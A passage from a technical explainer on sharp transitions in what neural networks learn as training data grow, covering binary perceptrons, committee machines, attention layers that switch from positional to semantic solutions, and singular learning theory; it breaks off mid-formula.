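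Mathematicians then tried to prove the result without replicas. In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Baum and Lyuu (1991) proved that above a sample ratio of 2.0821, the teacher is almost certainly the only network that fits the data. Lyuu and Rivin lowered this bound to 1.44797 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. They also showed that simple counting cannot lower it further, because below that value the average number of wrong students that fit the data grows exponentially. Haussler and colleagues report that computer searches through every possible network, for sizes up to N = 32, gave results consistent with the replica figure of 1.245.

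Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formula itself much later, in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, for a broad family of single-layer models. Their proof gradually transforms the learning problem into a simpler one whose entropy is easy to calculate. They evaluated the formula numerically and put the jump at 1.249, slightly above the figure in the lecture notes. The jump is therefore proven for the model in the limit of large N, though its exact location still depends on numerical integration.

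### When the data are sufficient but the algorithm fails

Above a sample ratio of 1.245, the data are enough to identify the teacher, but a learner still has to find it. Checking every network would work in principle, but even with only 100 weights, a computer testing a billion networks a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Barbier and colleagues compare the best possible learner with a fast algorithm called generalized approximate message passing (GAMP). GAMP keeps an estimate of each weight and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty, and repeatedly adjusts all of them to agree better with the labels. When N is large, a simple formula predicts the overlap with the teacher after each round. The points where GAMP can stop changing are the peaks and troughs of the same kind of curve that the replica method produces.

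GAMP starts with almost no overlap and climbs to the first peak it reaches. Just above α = 1.245, the peak at R = 1 is higher, but the lower peak still exists and GAMP stops there. The lower peak is a *metastable solution*, which is no longer the best solution but can still trap a learning algorithm. As α increases further, the trough between the peaks moves towards the lower peak. In Lucibello and Malatesta's calculation, the trough and the lower peak merge at about α = 1.492, and GAMP can then climb all the way to the teacher.

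A network with 1,000 weights has two critical dataset sizes. At about 1,245 examples, the teacher becomes the only network that fits the data, and at about 1,492, GAMP begins to find it. Barbier and colleagues call the interval between these sizes the hard phase. They knew of no efficient algorithm that did better than GAMP there and suspected that none exists, but left the question open. An earlier replica calculation had given the second threshold, but without a link to algorithms. Another had shown metastable states up to at least 1.628 examples per weight, which led to speculation that learners making random changes to their weights would stay stuck until the dataset reached that size.

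Other binary-weight models also have both thresholds. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (Cornacchia, Mignacco et al., 2022) analyses a teacher that sorts inputs into three classes. The jump comes at 2.45 examples per input dimension, and message passing succeeds only at 2.89 or above. Both figures are a little under twice those for two classes, which makes sense because the student now has two independent sets of binary weights to recover.

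The gap between the best possible learner and GAMP can be wider. Barbier and colleagues also consider a teacher that labels each input by whether the absolute value of its total exceeds a cutoff. When the cutoff makes the two labels equally common, the best possible learner does no better than guessing below a sample ratio of 1 and makes no errors above it, while GAMP needs a ratio of 1.566. A network with two hidden layers, trained with standard software, learned the rule only approximately, even with considerably more data.

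In the two-class perceptron, a developer could at least tell from the training error that the learner was stuck. Above 1.245 examples per weight, only the teacher fits every example, so any other student must get some wrong. This check works only if the labels are clean and the student can copy the teacher exactly. Otherwise, some training error would remain even at the best solution.

### A crowd of poor students

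The jump in the binary perceptron is a change from a poor approximation to the correct rule. Below the threshold, two students that fit the same data overlap with each other no more than with the teacher, so just before the jump they disagree on about 26% of new inputs. Training again could therefore produce a student that makes quite different mistakes, which means the learner isn't following a definite alternative rule such as "grass means cow". An ordinary test would also reveal the student's mistakes, whereas a model that has learned a shortcut can do well on every test drawn from the same source as its training data.

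Haussler and colleagues, however, also work through invented examples in which the number of rules peaks at several error rates, with a distinct group of rules at each peak. With two peaks, the error limit can fall in two jumps, first from a large group of poor rules to a smaller group of better ones, and then to the exact rule. Adding a third group with an intermediate error rate may make almost no difference. If that group is too small, the data rule it out before they rule out the larger, worse group, so it never determines the limit.

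Such a middle group could in principle consist of versions of a spurious rule. Whether it ever prevailed would then depend on its size as well as its accuracy, and a developer who saw one jump couldn't conclude that the model had learned the intended rule. But in all these examples only the intended rule makes no errors, so more data must eventually favour it. The calculation doesn't cover cases where two mechanisms both solve the training task, such as the rival attention mechanisms that physicists have analysed in more recent models.

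## Is the jump special to binary weights?

The binary perceptron's error jumps because the data rule out the teacher's closest neighbours before they rule out much worse students. If the perceptron's weights can take any value, some close neighbours always survive and the error falls smoothly. But binary weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for a jump. The error also jumps in some two-layer networks with continuous weights, and the jump in a binary perceptron can disappear if the labels are slightly noisy or the training method changes.

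### Weights that can take any value

The counting argument for binary weights also works for continuous ones, with the volume of weight settings in place of their number. Only the direction of a perceptron's arrow affects its answers. For large N, the share of directions that have overlap R with the teacher is roughly exp(N·½ ln(1 − R²)). Since R = cos(πε), where ε is the error rate, the average volume of students that have this error rate and fit the data is roughly exp(N·g), with

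g = ln sin(πε) + α ln(1 − ε).

When ε is small, g is close to ln(πε) − αε, which rises until ε reaches 1/α and then falls. The peak is therefore at an error rate of about 1/α, which falls towards zero as data accumulate, but it is never at the teacher itself. The full formula gives a peak at 15.5% for five examples per weight, 8.9% for ten, 4.7% for 20 and 2.4% for 40. The replica method gives lower errors, but they also fall as 1/α.

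A small step away from the teacher worsens the fit but raises the entropy. With binary weights, the loss in fit is larger than the gain in entropy, so the teacher is a separate peak. With continuous weights, however, the gain is always larger if the step is small enough, so there are always students between the poor ones and the perfect one.

With three classes, the jump also disappears when the teacher has Gaussian weights (random values from a bell curve) instead of binary ones. Cornacchia and colleagues analysed both cases and found that with Gaussian weights, the best achievable error falls smoothly, eventually as 1/α. Message passing achieves this error at every dataset size they plot. Ordinary training with a fixed ridge penalty improves more slowly, as 1/√α, so halving the error takes four times the data instead of twice.

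### How hidden units specialize

The jump can also occur in a two-layer network with continuous weights. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) studied a network whose hidden units are perceptrons that each output +1 or −1. The network outputs the sign of their sum. The teacher and the student have the same number of hidden units.

Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the output, so a student has to learn from the data that the teacher's units differ. With few examples, each student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit, and all the student's units do the same job. With enough examples, each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit, a change called *specialization*. A suitable order parameter is a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit minus its overlap with any other, which is zero until the units specialize. Specialization requires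 nonlinear hidden units. If each unit passed on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged, the output would depend only on the sum of the units' weights, and no amount of data could separate the units.

In a network with two hidden units and Gaussian weights, specialization is a continuous transition at about 2.04 examples per input dimension. With binary weights, the best solution jumps straight to perfect generalization at about 1.54. When the message-passing algorithm learns the binary weights, the units start to specialize at 1.58, without a jump, and the error drops to zero only at 1.99.

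With many hidden units, though still far fewer than inputs, specialization becomes a jump even when the weights are Gaussian. A specialized solution first appears at about 7.17 examples per weight, but it becomes the best one only at 7.65. Until then, the error levels off at about 28%, because the student has learned the sum of the teacher units' weights but nothing about the individual units. After the jump, the error eventually falls as 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight.

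Message passing needs much more data to leave the 28% plateau. Aubin and colleagues calculate that it needs at least on the order of K² examples per input dimension, where K is the number of hidden units. With 100 hidden units, the best solution specializes at about 765 examples per input dimension, while message passing needs roughly 10,000, up to an unknown constant factor. Their proof of the underlying replica formula relies on one unproven technical assumption.

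### The effect of the activation function and training noise

The sign function in these committee machines gives each hidden unit only two possible votes. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) compared two smoother activation functions, again with many hidden units and far more inputs than hidden units. ReLU outputs a unit's total if it is positive and zero otherwise, while Erf is an S-shaped curve. The researchers also varied the noise in training. The table combines their results with the one for sign units.

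| Activation | What the network predicts | Training noise | How the units specialize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | A label | None | Jump |
| ReLU | A number | Moderate | Continuous transition |
| ReLU | A number | Almost none | Jump |
| Erf | A number | Moderate or almost none | Jump |
| ReLU or Erf | A label | Almost none | Continuous transition, with far fewer examples |

In the last row, the units specialize when the number of examples is proportional to the number of inputs, not the number of weights. The two ReLU rows for predicting a number differ only in how strictly training minimizes the loss, so the network's design and training data alone don't determine the kind of transition.

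Less noise produces a jump because it makes a third kind of solution, which Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call memorization, the best one on small datasets. Students trained on the same examples develop similar hidden units that don't align with the teacher's, so they arrive at a similar wrong answer. In the binary perceptron, by contrast, students overlap with each other no more than with the teacher. The memorized answer depends on the particular training examples, so it isn't a spurious rule that holds across the whole source.

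Pérez Ortiz and colleagues also trained students with ten hidden units and 500 inputs, or 5,000 weights. With clean labels, an ideal learner would make no errors once it had one example per weight. Gradient descent from random starting weights reached the specialized solution only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU (11,500 examples) and 2.5 for Erf (12,500 examples), well above the predicted jumps.

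The best strength for the training penalty can also drop abruptly as the dataset grows. On small datasets, a strong penalty works best because it prevents memorization. Once there is enough data for specialization, the penalty has to be much weaker, or the student's units can't align with the teacher's. A developer who tuned the penalty in a small pilot run and kept it for the full dataset could therefore prevent the specialization that the extra data would otherwise allow.

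### Wide networks

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analysed networks whose number of hidden units grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. A network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, for example, has 20,000 weights in its first layer. Because the number of these weights grows as d², the number of examples has to grow as d² too.

With little training data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, a rule that uses single inputs and products of pairs. This rule's error doesn't depend on whether the teacher's hidden weights are binary or Gaussian. Above a threshold amount of data, individual student units begin to align with the teacher's. This is closer to a change of rule than the binary perceptron's jump, because the students all learn the same simpler rule before they specialize. Unlike a shortcut, though,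 the simpler rule is visibly worse on ordinary test data.

Whether the change is a jump depends largely on the output weights, which set how strongly each hidden unit affects the answer. If these weights are all equal, the units specialize together in a jump. Barbier and colleagues also tried output weights of two strengths, one three times the other. The strong units specialized first and accounted for most of the improvement, and the weak ones followed at a larger dataset size. With Gaussian output weights, the units specialize in a long sequence of transitions, from the strongest to the weakest, and the overall change is smoother.

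Whether the error falls before the units specialize depends on the activation function. With ReLU, it falls as the student learns the quadratic part of the teacher. The S-shaped function tanh has no quadratic part, and the student has already learned the linear part, so the error stays flat up to the threshold and then drops. Before the threshold, a developer who measured only the error would conclude that more data had stopped helping. If the activation is purely quadratic, the units never specialize. Rotating the hidden weights among themselves can leave the output unchanged, just as x² + y² stays the same when the axes rotate, so the data can't identify individual units.

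Adding a second hidden layer makes the teacher harder to learn, and the layer nearest the input specializes first. With equal output weights, the second layer still jumps.

Large networks may never reach the specialized solution in practice. Barbier and colleagues trained students with equal output weights using Adam, a standard optimizer, and found that the error fell quickly to a plateau and stayed there. The time needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Giving the student five times as many hidden units as the teacher lowered the plateau, but the error remained above that of the specialized solution. Their tests didn't settle whether training is this slow with Gaussian output weights.

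### Training a distribution over weights

A change of training method can remove the jump even in the binary perceptron. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical mechanics of continual learning*, kept the binary weights but trained a probability for each one. The learner adjusts the average value mᵢ of each weight, which can be anywhere between −1 and +1, and takes its sign at the end. For an input x with correct label y, the loss is

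−ln Φ(y Σ mᵢxᵢ / √Σ(1 − mᵢ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the average weights favour the correct label, and the bottom measures how uncertain the weights still are. Training can therefore move a weight gradually from undecided to nearly certain, instead of flipping it from −1 to +1.

With trained probabilities, the error falls continuously to zero near 1.7 examples per weight instead of jumping to zero at 1.245, and the metastable state disappears. This method approaches the teacher gradually but needs more data than either the ideal learner or message passing, which succeeds from about 1.492 examples per weight.

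The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker than the evidence for the original jump. In simulations, gradient descent reached zero error above 1.7, and training took longest near that point. The replica calculation gives an error below 1% there, but it is numerically inaccurate for very small errors, and its simplest form may fail when training noise is low. Li and colleagues therefore describe perfect generalization in the noiseless limit as a conjecture.

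### Which assumptions matter

In most of these calculations, the student can copy the teacher exactly, an assumption that is essential for the binary perceptron. In *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Sporre gave the teacher extra inputs that the student couldn't see, which has the same effect as adding noise to the labels. If the student sees a fraction γ² of the teacher's inputs, its error rate is arccos(γR)/π, where R is the overlap on the weights they have in common.

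With very noisy training, the jump disappears once γ falls below 0.965, where the student lacks about 7% of the inputs. A more refined replica calculation puts the limit at 0.995, where the student lacks about 1% of the inputs and even the best student has an error rate of about 3%. With a smaller mismatch, the jump still occurs but leads to a good solution that keeps improving, not to the best one.

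Such a small amount of noise can remove the jump because it restores the students whose weights are close to the teacher's. With clean labels, getting one weight in 10,000 wrong adds 0.64 percentage points to the error rate. At γ = 0.995, the same error adds only about 0.06 points, so these students are no longer the first to be eliminated. Sporre describes two regions of weight space, one poor and one good, which grow with the noise until they merge.

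The jump persists under some other kinds of mismatch. Sporre also studied a committee machine whose hidden units each receive a separate set of inputs. If the teacher has extra hidden units but no extra inputs per unit, the refined calculation still gives a jump to the best solution, however large the mismatch. The specialization jump in wide networks also occurs with some label noise, which Barbier and colleagues included in their calculations.

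The assumption that inputs are random is less well tested. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call independent inputs a key limitation of their theory. Barbier and colleagues replaced them with correlated inputs and with small images of handwritten digits, and their predictions still matched the simulations well, except on small datasets of digits. But a random teacher network still labelled the images, and its output weights were Gaussian, which makes the change smoother anyway. The test therefore supports the theory's error predictions but doesn't show that a jump still occurs with real images.

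The jump also depends on the data growing in proportion to the number of weights. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, a wide network behaves like a linear model and its units don't specialize. Barbier and colleagues argue that large language models are in a comparable regime because developers scale parameters and training text together. But scaling both in step keeps the sample ratio the same, so it wouldn't by itself take a network across a threshold set by that ratio. In these teacher-student models, the teacher also usually grows with the student, whereas a real task doesn't become more complicated when a developer trains a larger network.

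When the inputs are independent, there is also no shortcut to learn, because no other feature is correlated with the ones the teacher uses. A model can predict the labels only by approximating the teacher, so every jump in the best solution is towards the intended rule.

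## Can the best-fitting solution switch from one mechanism to another?

A student can often imitate its teacher in more than one way when the inputs have structure, such as the order of words in a sentence. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analyses a small network that can combine words according to either their positions or their meanings. The solution with the lowest training loss uses position when there are few training sentences and switches to meaning when there are more sentences of the same kind. This is the closest solved example of the amount of data alone changing the rule.

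### How attention mixes words

A language model represents each word as a list of d numbers, called its vector. An *attention layer* replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of all the words in the sentence. In "the bank of the river", for example, the new vector for "bank" might contain a large share of the vector for "river", which helps later layers distinguish a riverbank from a bank that lends money.

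The shares come from scores, and in the layer that Cui and colleagues studied, a single arrow of d trainable weights determines every score. Projecting a word's vector onto the arrow gives a number, h, and the score between two words is the product of their h values. The *softmax* function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the shares add up to 1. For example, if h is 0.5 for the first word of a two-word sentence and −0.5 for the second, the first word's score is 0.25 with itself and −0.25 with the second word. Its new vector is then 62% its old vector and 38% the second word's.

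This calculation doesn't depend on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Designers therefore add a *positional encoding* to each word. This is a fixed vector that depends only on the word's place in the sentence. In the two-word model, the encoding is p for the first word and −p for the second.

The layer can now work in two ways. If its arrow points along p, the encoding adds a constant m to the first word's number and subtracts m from the second's. With m = 0.45, this alone would make each word keep 60% of itself in every sentence. Cui and colleagues call this *positional attention*. If the arrow points in a direction unrelated to p, the shares depend on which words are in the sentence, which is *semantic attention*. The words are random vectors, so a word's "meaning" here is just how far its vector extends along one hidden direction.

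### Two solutions to the same task

The teacher uses both mechanisms. It mixes the words of each sentence with the shares

(1 − ω) × softmax(h\*ᵢh\*ⱼ) + ω × A,

where h\* is a word's projection onto the teacher's own arrow and A is a fixed table in which each word keeps 60% of itself and takes 40% from the other. The mixing parameter ω sets how much of the task depends on position. At ω = 0 only meaning matters, and at ω = 1 only position does.

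With ω = 0.3, the first word keeps about 62% of itself if its h\* is 0.5 and the second word's is −0.5. If the second word's h\* is 1 instead, the first word keeps about 49%. A student that ignores the words can't reproduce this difference.

Training adjusts the student's single arrow to minimize the squared error plus a ridge penalty. The overlap θ measures how closely this arrow aligns with the teacher's, and so how much the student uses meaning. The overlap m measures how closely it aligns with p, and so how much the student uses position.

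Cui and colleagues found two important minima of the training loss. In the *positional solution*, m is above zero and θ is zero. In the *semantic solution*, θ is above zero and m is zero. The equations may have other solutions, but the researchers found none with a lower loss. They derived the equations with the replica method and again by analysing a message-passing algorithm. Neither derivation is a full proof, and the second assumes that the algorithm converges.

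Which minimum is lower depends on the sample ratio α, here the number of training sentences divided by d. The positional solution has the lower training loss when α is below a critical value, α_c, and the semantic solution does when α is above it. At α_c, the best solution undergoes a first-order transition in which its m drops to zero and its θ jumps up from zero.

More data never changed which of the two fixed rules was preferred in Li's model of a shortcut, but here training refits the arrow to each dataset. With 1,000 weights and a few hundred sentences, a student can lower its loss by fitting chance patterns in the sample, and the size of this reduction differs between minima. The ridge penalty also matters more when there are few sentences. Both effects shrink as the number of sentences grows, and the semantic solution then has the lower loss because it matches the teacher more closely.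 This learner takes the setting with the lowest loss, so the free energy is just the training loss, and the number of solutions of each kind doesn't matter as it did in the binary perceptron, where it was decisive.

The critical sample ratio generally rises with ω. When the teacher relies more on position, its answers depend less on meaning, so the student needs more sentences to detect that dependence.

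### Testing the prediction

To test the theory, Cui and colleagues trained students on two-word sentences with d = 1,000 and ω = 0.3. They ran gradient descent for 5,000 passes through the dataset, starting from either the position direction or the teacher's arrow, and averaged each result over 24 random versions of the problem. The two starts led to different minima. The measured overlaps and the gap in training loss agreed well with the theory, including the switch in which minimum had the lower loss. The paper marks α_c on its plots without giving a value, but at ω = 0.3 it is below 2, which corresponds to fewer than 2,000 sentences.

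The researchers also checked that the theory, which assumes infinitely large d, becomes more accurate as d grows. They held α at 1.5 and raised d from 10 to 500, with 30 runs at each size. As d grew, the overlaps varied less between runs and converged to different values for the two minima.

The switch also occurred in several variants of the model:

- With a different positional table A, the overall pattern was the same but the threshold moved.
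- When the two words in a sentence were correlated, the switch seemed to need more data.
- Standard attention layers use two sets of weights to compute scores, called queries and keys. Training these separately, instead of using one arrow for both, also raised the threshold.
- Adding a trainable matrix that transforms the words before the layer mixes them changed little.
- With two arrows instead of one, the results were noisier. Starting one arrow at each solution did about as well as the better of starting both at the positional solution and starting both at the semantic one.

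Cui and colleagues tested these variants only in simulation, and again started training near the solutions they wanted to compare.

### When attention beats a fixed mixture

A simpler model can still outperform attention after attention learns the semantic solution. Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a baseline that uses the same shares in every sentence. For two words, this baseline has four trainable numbers, so in the large-d limit even a small sample ratio is enough to learn their best values perfectly. These values are the averages of the teacher's shares. At ω = 0.3, each word keeps about 57% of itself on average.

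Below α_c, the attention layer and the baseline both rely on position, but the attention layer did worse in the main experiment. Its arrow responds to the words as well as their positions, so its shares, unlike the baseline's, vary from sentence to sentence even when the layer has learned nothing about the teacher's arrow.

Above α_c, the attention layer's test error falls noticeably, but the layer beats the baseline only above a second threshold, α_l. In every setting the researchers tried, α_l was at least as high as α_c, and at ω = 0.3 it was below 2. Between the two thresholds, the attention layer's best solution uses meaning but has a higher test error than the baseline. A developer who compared only test errors on a dataset of that size would choose the baseline and might wrongly conclude that attention had learned nothing about meaning.

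### Would ordinary training make the switch?

In the main experiments, gradient descent reached the semantic minimum because it started at the teacher's weights. A developer can't start there, since the purpose of training is to find those weights.

Cui and colleagues also tried random starts, using the Adam optimizer with d = 100 and α = 2. The semantic solution has the lower loss at that sample ratio, but only some of the 140 runs reached it. Others ended in the positional minimum or in neither. At larger d, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many found neither. Above α_c, the positional solution is metastable, and training can still get stuck there, as it can in the poor solutions of the binary perceptron. A developer could therefore have enough data for the semantic solution to be the best one and still get a model that uses position.

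Cui and colleagues say it is unclear whether any learning algorithm would reliably find the lower minimum from a random start as the system grows.

### Is the positional solution a spurious rule?

The positional solution is only partly spurious, because the teacher does use position. At ω = 0.3, nearly a third of the teacher's mixing follows the fixed table. Even the part that depends on meaning follows a positional pattern on average. A word's score with itself is never negative, so its own weight in the mix tends to be more than half.

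The semantic solution doesn't exactly match the intended rule either. It has no overlap with p, so it can't represent the teacher's positional part separately and can only imitate it through the extra weight each word puts on itself. The switch therefore replaces one approximation with a better one.

The two solutions also disagree much more often than a shortcut and an intended rule usually do. The positional solution gets the shares at least slightly wrong in almost every sentence, so nearly every training example distinguishes them. The switch is also easier to detect because it lowers the error on ordinary test sentences.

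A second experiment by Cui and colleagues is closer to the situation that worries developers, in which two mechanisms do equally well on ordinary tests. They trained a small transformer to count how often each letter in a sequence appears. Given A, D, D, C, it should answer 1, 2, 2, 1. The researchers disabled either the positional or the semantic part of the attention layer and trained each version on 35,000 sequences of 15 letters, drawn from an alphabet of 15.

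Both versions were more than 99.8% accurate on new sequences, so an accuracy test could not have distinguished them. In the semantic version, identical letters attended to each other. In the positional version, each letter attended about equally to the others, whatever they were, and the next layer did the counting. When the researchers then re-enabled the disabled parts, slightly perturbed the weights and continued training, each network kept its mechanism. The experiment shows that two accurate mechanisms can coexist, but it used a single dataset size, so it did not test whether more data would cause a switch between them.

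### Deeper networks and random starts

The three later studies below extend parts of this analysis to deeper networks and ordinary training, but none shows the same switch from position to meaning in those settings.

In *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied networks with several attention layers. They calculated how well an ideal learner could do if it knew everything about the teacher except its weights. In a two-layer network, the layers become learnable at different sample ratios, so a dataset may be large enough to reveal something about one layer's weights but nothing about the other's. Deeper attention networks therefore also have sharp thresholds. But this model has no positional encodings, so it has no positional solution that a semantic one could replace as the best fit.

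*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) follows the training of a single attention layer from random starting weights. At first the student's weight vector is almost unrelated to both the position direction and the teacher's weight vector, with overlaps typically around 0.03 when d = 1,000. Escaping this uninformative start takes most of the training examples, after which the student's vector quickly aligns with one or both directions. Positional encodings can speed up the escape, but they also give the student's vector another direction to align with.

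In the setting of Cui and colleagues, Arnaboldi and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent sometimes ends in the positional minimum even though the semantic one has a lower loss. Their method uses each example only once, so training approximately descends the average loss over all possible sentences. That loss doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so there is no critical dataset size. If the model settles in the positional minimum, training on more sentences of the same kind should not move it out.

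The best evidence that ordinary training can follow a jump in an attention layer's best-fitting solution comes from a different task. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a single layer to replace each item in a random sequence with the item before it. This copying is the first step in a circuit that language models use to continue repeated patterns. In the paper's main example, the sequences had 25 items of five types.

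With few training sequences, the layer gives each of the 25 positions 4% of its attention, so it learns only how common each type is in the sequence. At about 300 training sequences, it jumps to copying the previous item. The theory is Bayesian, so the free energy again includes the number of weight settings that produce each attention pattern. The free energy has two minima, which become equally deep at the jump. The researchers confirmed the prediction by sampling weights from the Bayesian posterior and by training with Adam. Every Adam run with softmax attention reached the better minimum, so this layer didn't get trapped as the student models of Cui and colleagues did.

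Softmax makes it inefficient to move gradually towards copying. If all other positions score 0, raising the previous position's score from 0 to 1 increases its share of attention only from 4% to 10%, while raising it to 5 increases the share to 86%. The penalty on a score grows with its square, so a model with a moderate score is heavily penalized but still copies poorly. This leaves two separate solutions with a barrier between them.

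Lavie and colleagues also tested *linear attention*, which uses the scores directly instead of passing them through softmax. In theory, this layer starts to attend equally to all positions when the dataset has about 23 sequences, in a continuous transition. It then shifts towards copying in a gradual crossover centred on about 322 sequences. A developer could therefore see copying develop as the dataset grew, whereas with softmax, Lavie and colleagues found no such warning before the jump.

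These calculations assume strong regularization and very long word vectors, and the researchers have only outlined a version for several layers. Both competing patterns are positional, since one attends to every position and the other to the previous one. Only copying solves the task, so this jump is towards the intended rule, as in the simpler teacher-student models.

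## How does a Bayesian learner trade fit against complexity as data grow?

Each critical dataset size so far came from a calculation for one kind of network. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides an approximate formula for a much wider range of models. The formula compares two groups of solutions mainly by the loss of the best solution in each group and how precisely the weights must be set to reach it.

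The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. The probabilities it starts with, before any data arrive, are the *prior*. It multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that the setting gives to the observed answers, then rescales these products to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. The free energy of a group of settings is minus the natural logarithm of the sum of the group's products before rescaling, so a group whose free energy is 3 lower than another's is about 20 times as probable under the posterior.

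### Watanabe's formula

For the settings around a locally best solution,

free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n + c.

L is the best solution's average loss per example, so nL is its total misfit to the data. The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures the solution's effective complexity. The last term, c, contains all the terms that grow more slowly than ln n, including the effect of the prior.

In the toy network with 20 on/off weights, the penalty for being rare was fixed at 6.9 points, because an exact setting stays exact however much data arrives. With continuous weights, a setting can be slightly off, and detecting that takes a larger dataset. With n examples, a learner can detect differences in average loss of about 1/n, because a difference that size changes the total misfit by about one point. The penalty therefore depends on the share of settings whose average loss is within 1/n of the best.

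The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the share of parameter settings within ε of the best loss shrinks as ε decreases. This share is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Setting ε = 1/n gives n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ ln n.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compare two losses that each depend on two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the first region 10,000-fold but the second only tenfold. The second solution is simpler as measured by λ, although both have two weights.

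In a model where every parameter has its own separate effect, λ is half the number of parameters. It is usually lower in a neural network, because some changes to the weights don't affect the output. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction to open problems for mathematicians, notes that λ also determines how quickly a Bayesian learner's predictions improve. If the model can represent the truth exactly, the learner's expected excess error after n examples is about λ/n.

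Now suppose one solution is simple and another is more complex but fits better. Let ΔL be the difference in their losses and Δλ the difference in their learning coefficients, both taken as positive. The better fit is worth nΔL points and the extra complexity costs Δλ ln n. Ignoring the constants, the two solutions are equally probable when

n / ln n = Δλ / ΔL.

The left side keeps rising once n is above 3, and n eventually exceeds any multiple of ln n, so the learner switches only once, from the simple solution to the accurate one.

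### Pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to work out λ exactly. The network's task is to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. In each example, one input chosen at random lies between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in the best solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The *5-gon* represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while the *6-gon* represents all six.

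The average squared error, L in the formula, is 0.06874 for the 5-gon and 0.04819 for the 6-gon. Most of the 5-gon's error comes from the input it ignores, where its error averages 1/3. On each of the other five inputs, its error averages about 0.016, compared with 0.048 for the 6-gon. The 6-gon is better overall but about three times worse on five of the six inputs, so switching between them changes what the network does.

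Each learning coefficient λ here is half the number of directions in which changing the network's parameters affects the loss. The network has 18 parameters, two for each of its six arrows and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 such directions and a λ of 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This removes three more directions, leaving 14 and a λ of 7.

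With Δλ = 1.5 and ΔL = 0.02055, the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon should come when n/ln n reaches 73, at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also estimated the difference in the constants, which raised the prediction to 601. To check this, they sampled from the posterior with a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their probability, and counted how often each polygon appeared across ten datasets of each size. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples.

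Most of the gap between 445 and the sampled result therefore comes from the constants. The prior was a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, which makes large weights improbable. The 6-gon has more and longer arrows than the 5-gon, so its prior density is about 16 times lower, which adds 2.75 points to its free energy. At 601 examples, the difference in λ contributes 9.6 points, so the constant is more than a quarter as large. Chen and colleagues assumed that the prior makes the main contribution to c and said that the other constant terms are poorly understood. The match with sampling supports that assumption in this network, but it doesn't show how to calculate the constants in others.

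The switch is also fairly gradual. With the constant included, the 6-gon's probability relative to the 5-gon's rises from 10% to 90% as the data grow from about 480 to 720 examples.

Another solution, the *5⁺-gon*, is not preferred at any amount of data. It also has five arrows, but it always guesses the sixth input's average value, 1/12, instead of zero. Its loss is 0.06180, lower than the 5-gon's, but the need to set this guess precisely raises λ to 8.5. By the formula, it would overtake the 5-gon at about 1,600 examples, but the 6-gon overtakes both long before then. The intermediate group of rules in the examples by Haussler and colleagues failed to prevail for a similar reason.

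### How many distinguishing examples are enough?

The formula also shows how the share of distinguishing examples affects the critical dataset size. In an invented example, the intended rule's λ is 50 higher than the spurious rule's. The two rules fit ordinary examples equally well, but the intended rule's loss is 2 lower on each distinguishing example, so it gives the correct answer about seven times the probability that the spurious rule does.

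If 1% of examples are distinguishing, ΔL is 0.02 and n/ln n has to reach 2,500, so the switch comes at about 25,350 examples. If 5% are distinguishing, it comes at about 4,170. The second dataset is about six times smaller but contains a similar number of distinguishing examples, about 210 compared with 250. This is because k distinguishing examples contribute 2k points, which must equal the penalty of 50 ln n at the switch. That gives k = 25 ln n, which rises only slowly with the size of the dataset. At a share of 0.1%, the switch would need about 317,000 examples, including 317 distinguishing ones.

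Near the critical size in the 1% case, the odds go from nine to one against the intended rule to nine to one in its favour over about 240 examples, or 1% of the dataset. This switch is much sharper than the one between polygons, but the size at which it happens varies between datasets. A set of 25,350 examples contains 253 distinguishing ones on average, and that number typically varies by about 16 either way by chance, which is enough to shift the switch by roughly 1,800 examples.

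Constants can matter more than this chance variation. If the prior put the intended rule at a 500-point disadvantage, the switch in the 1% case would come at about 52,000 examples instead of 25,350. A disadvantage of that size is plausible in a network with millions of weights, because small contributions from each weight would add up.

### When both rules fit equally well

If two rules agree on every possible training example, as shape and position do for the stars and moons, ΔL is zero and the nL terms cancel. The λ ln n terms don't. The odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ are then

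constant × n^Δλ,

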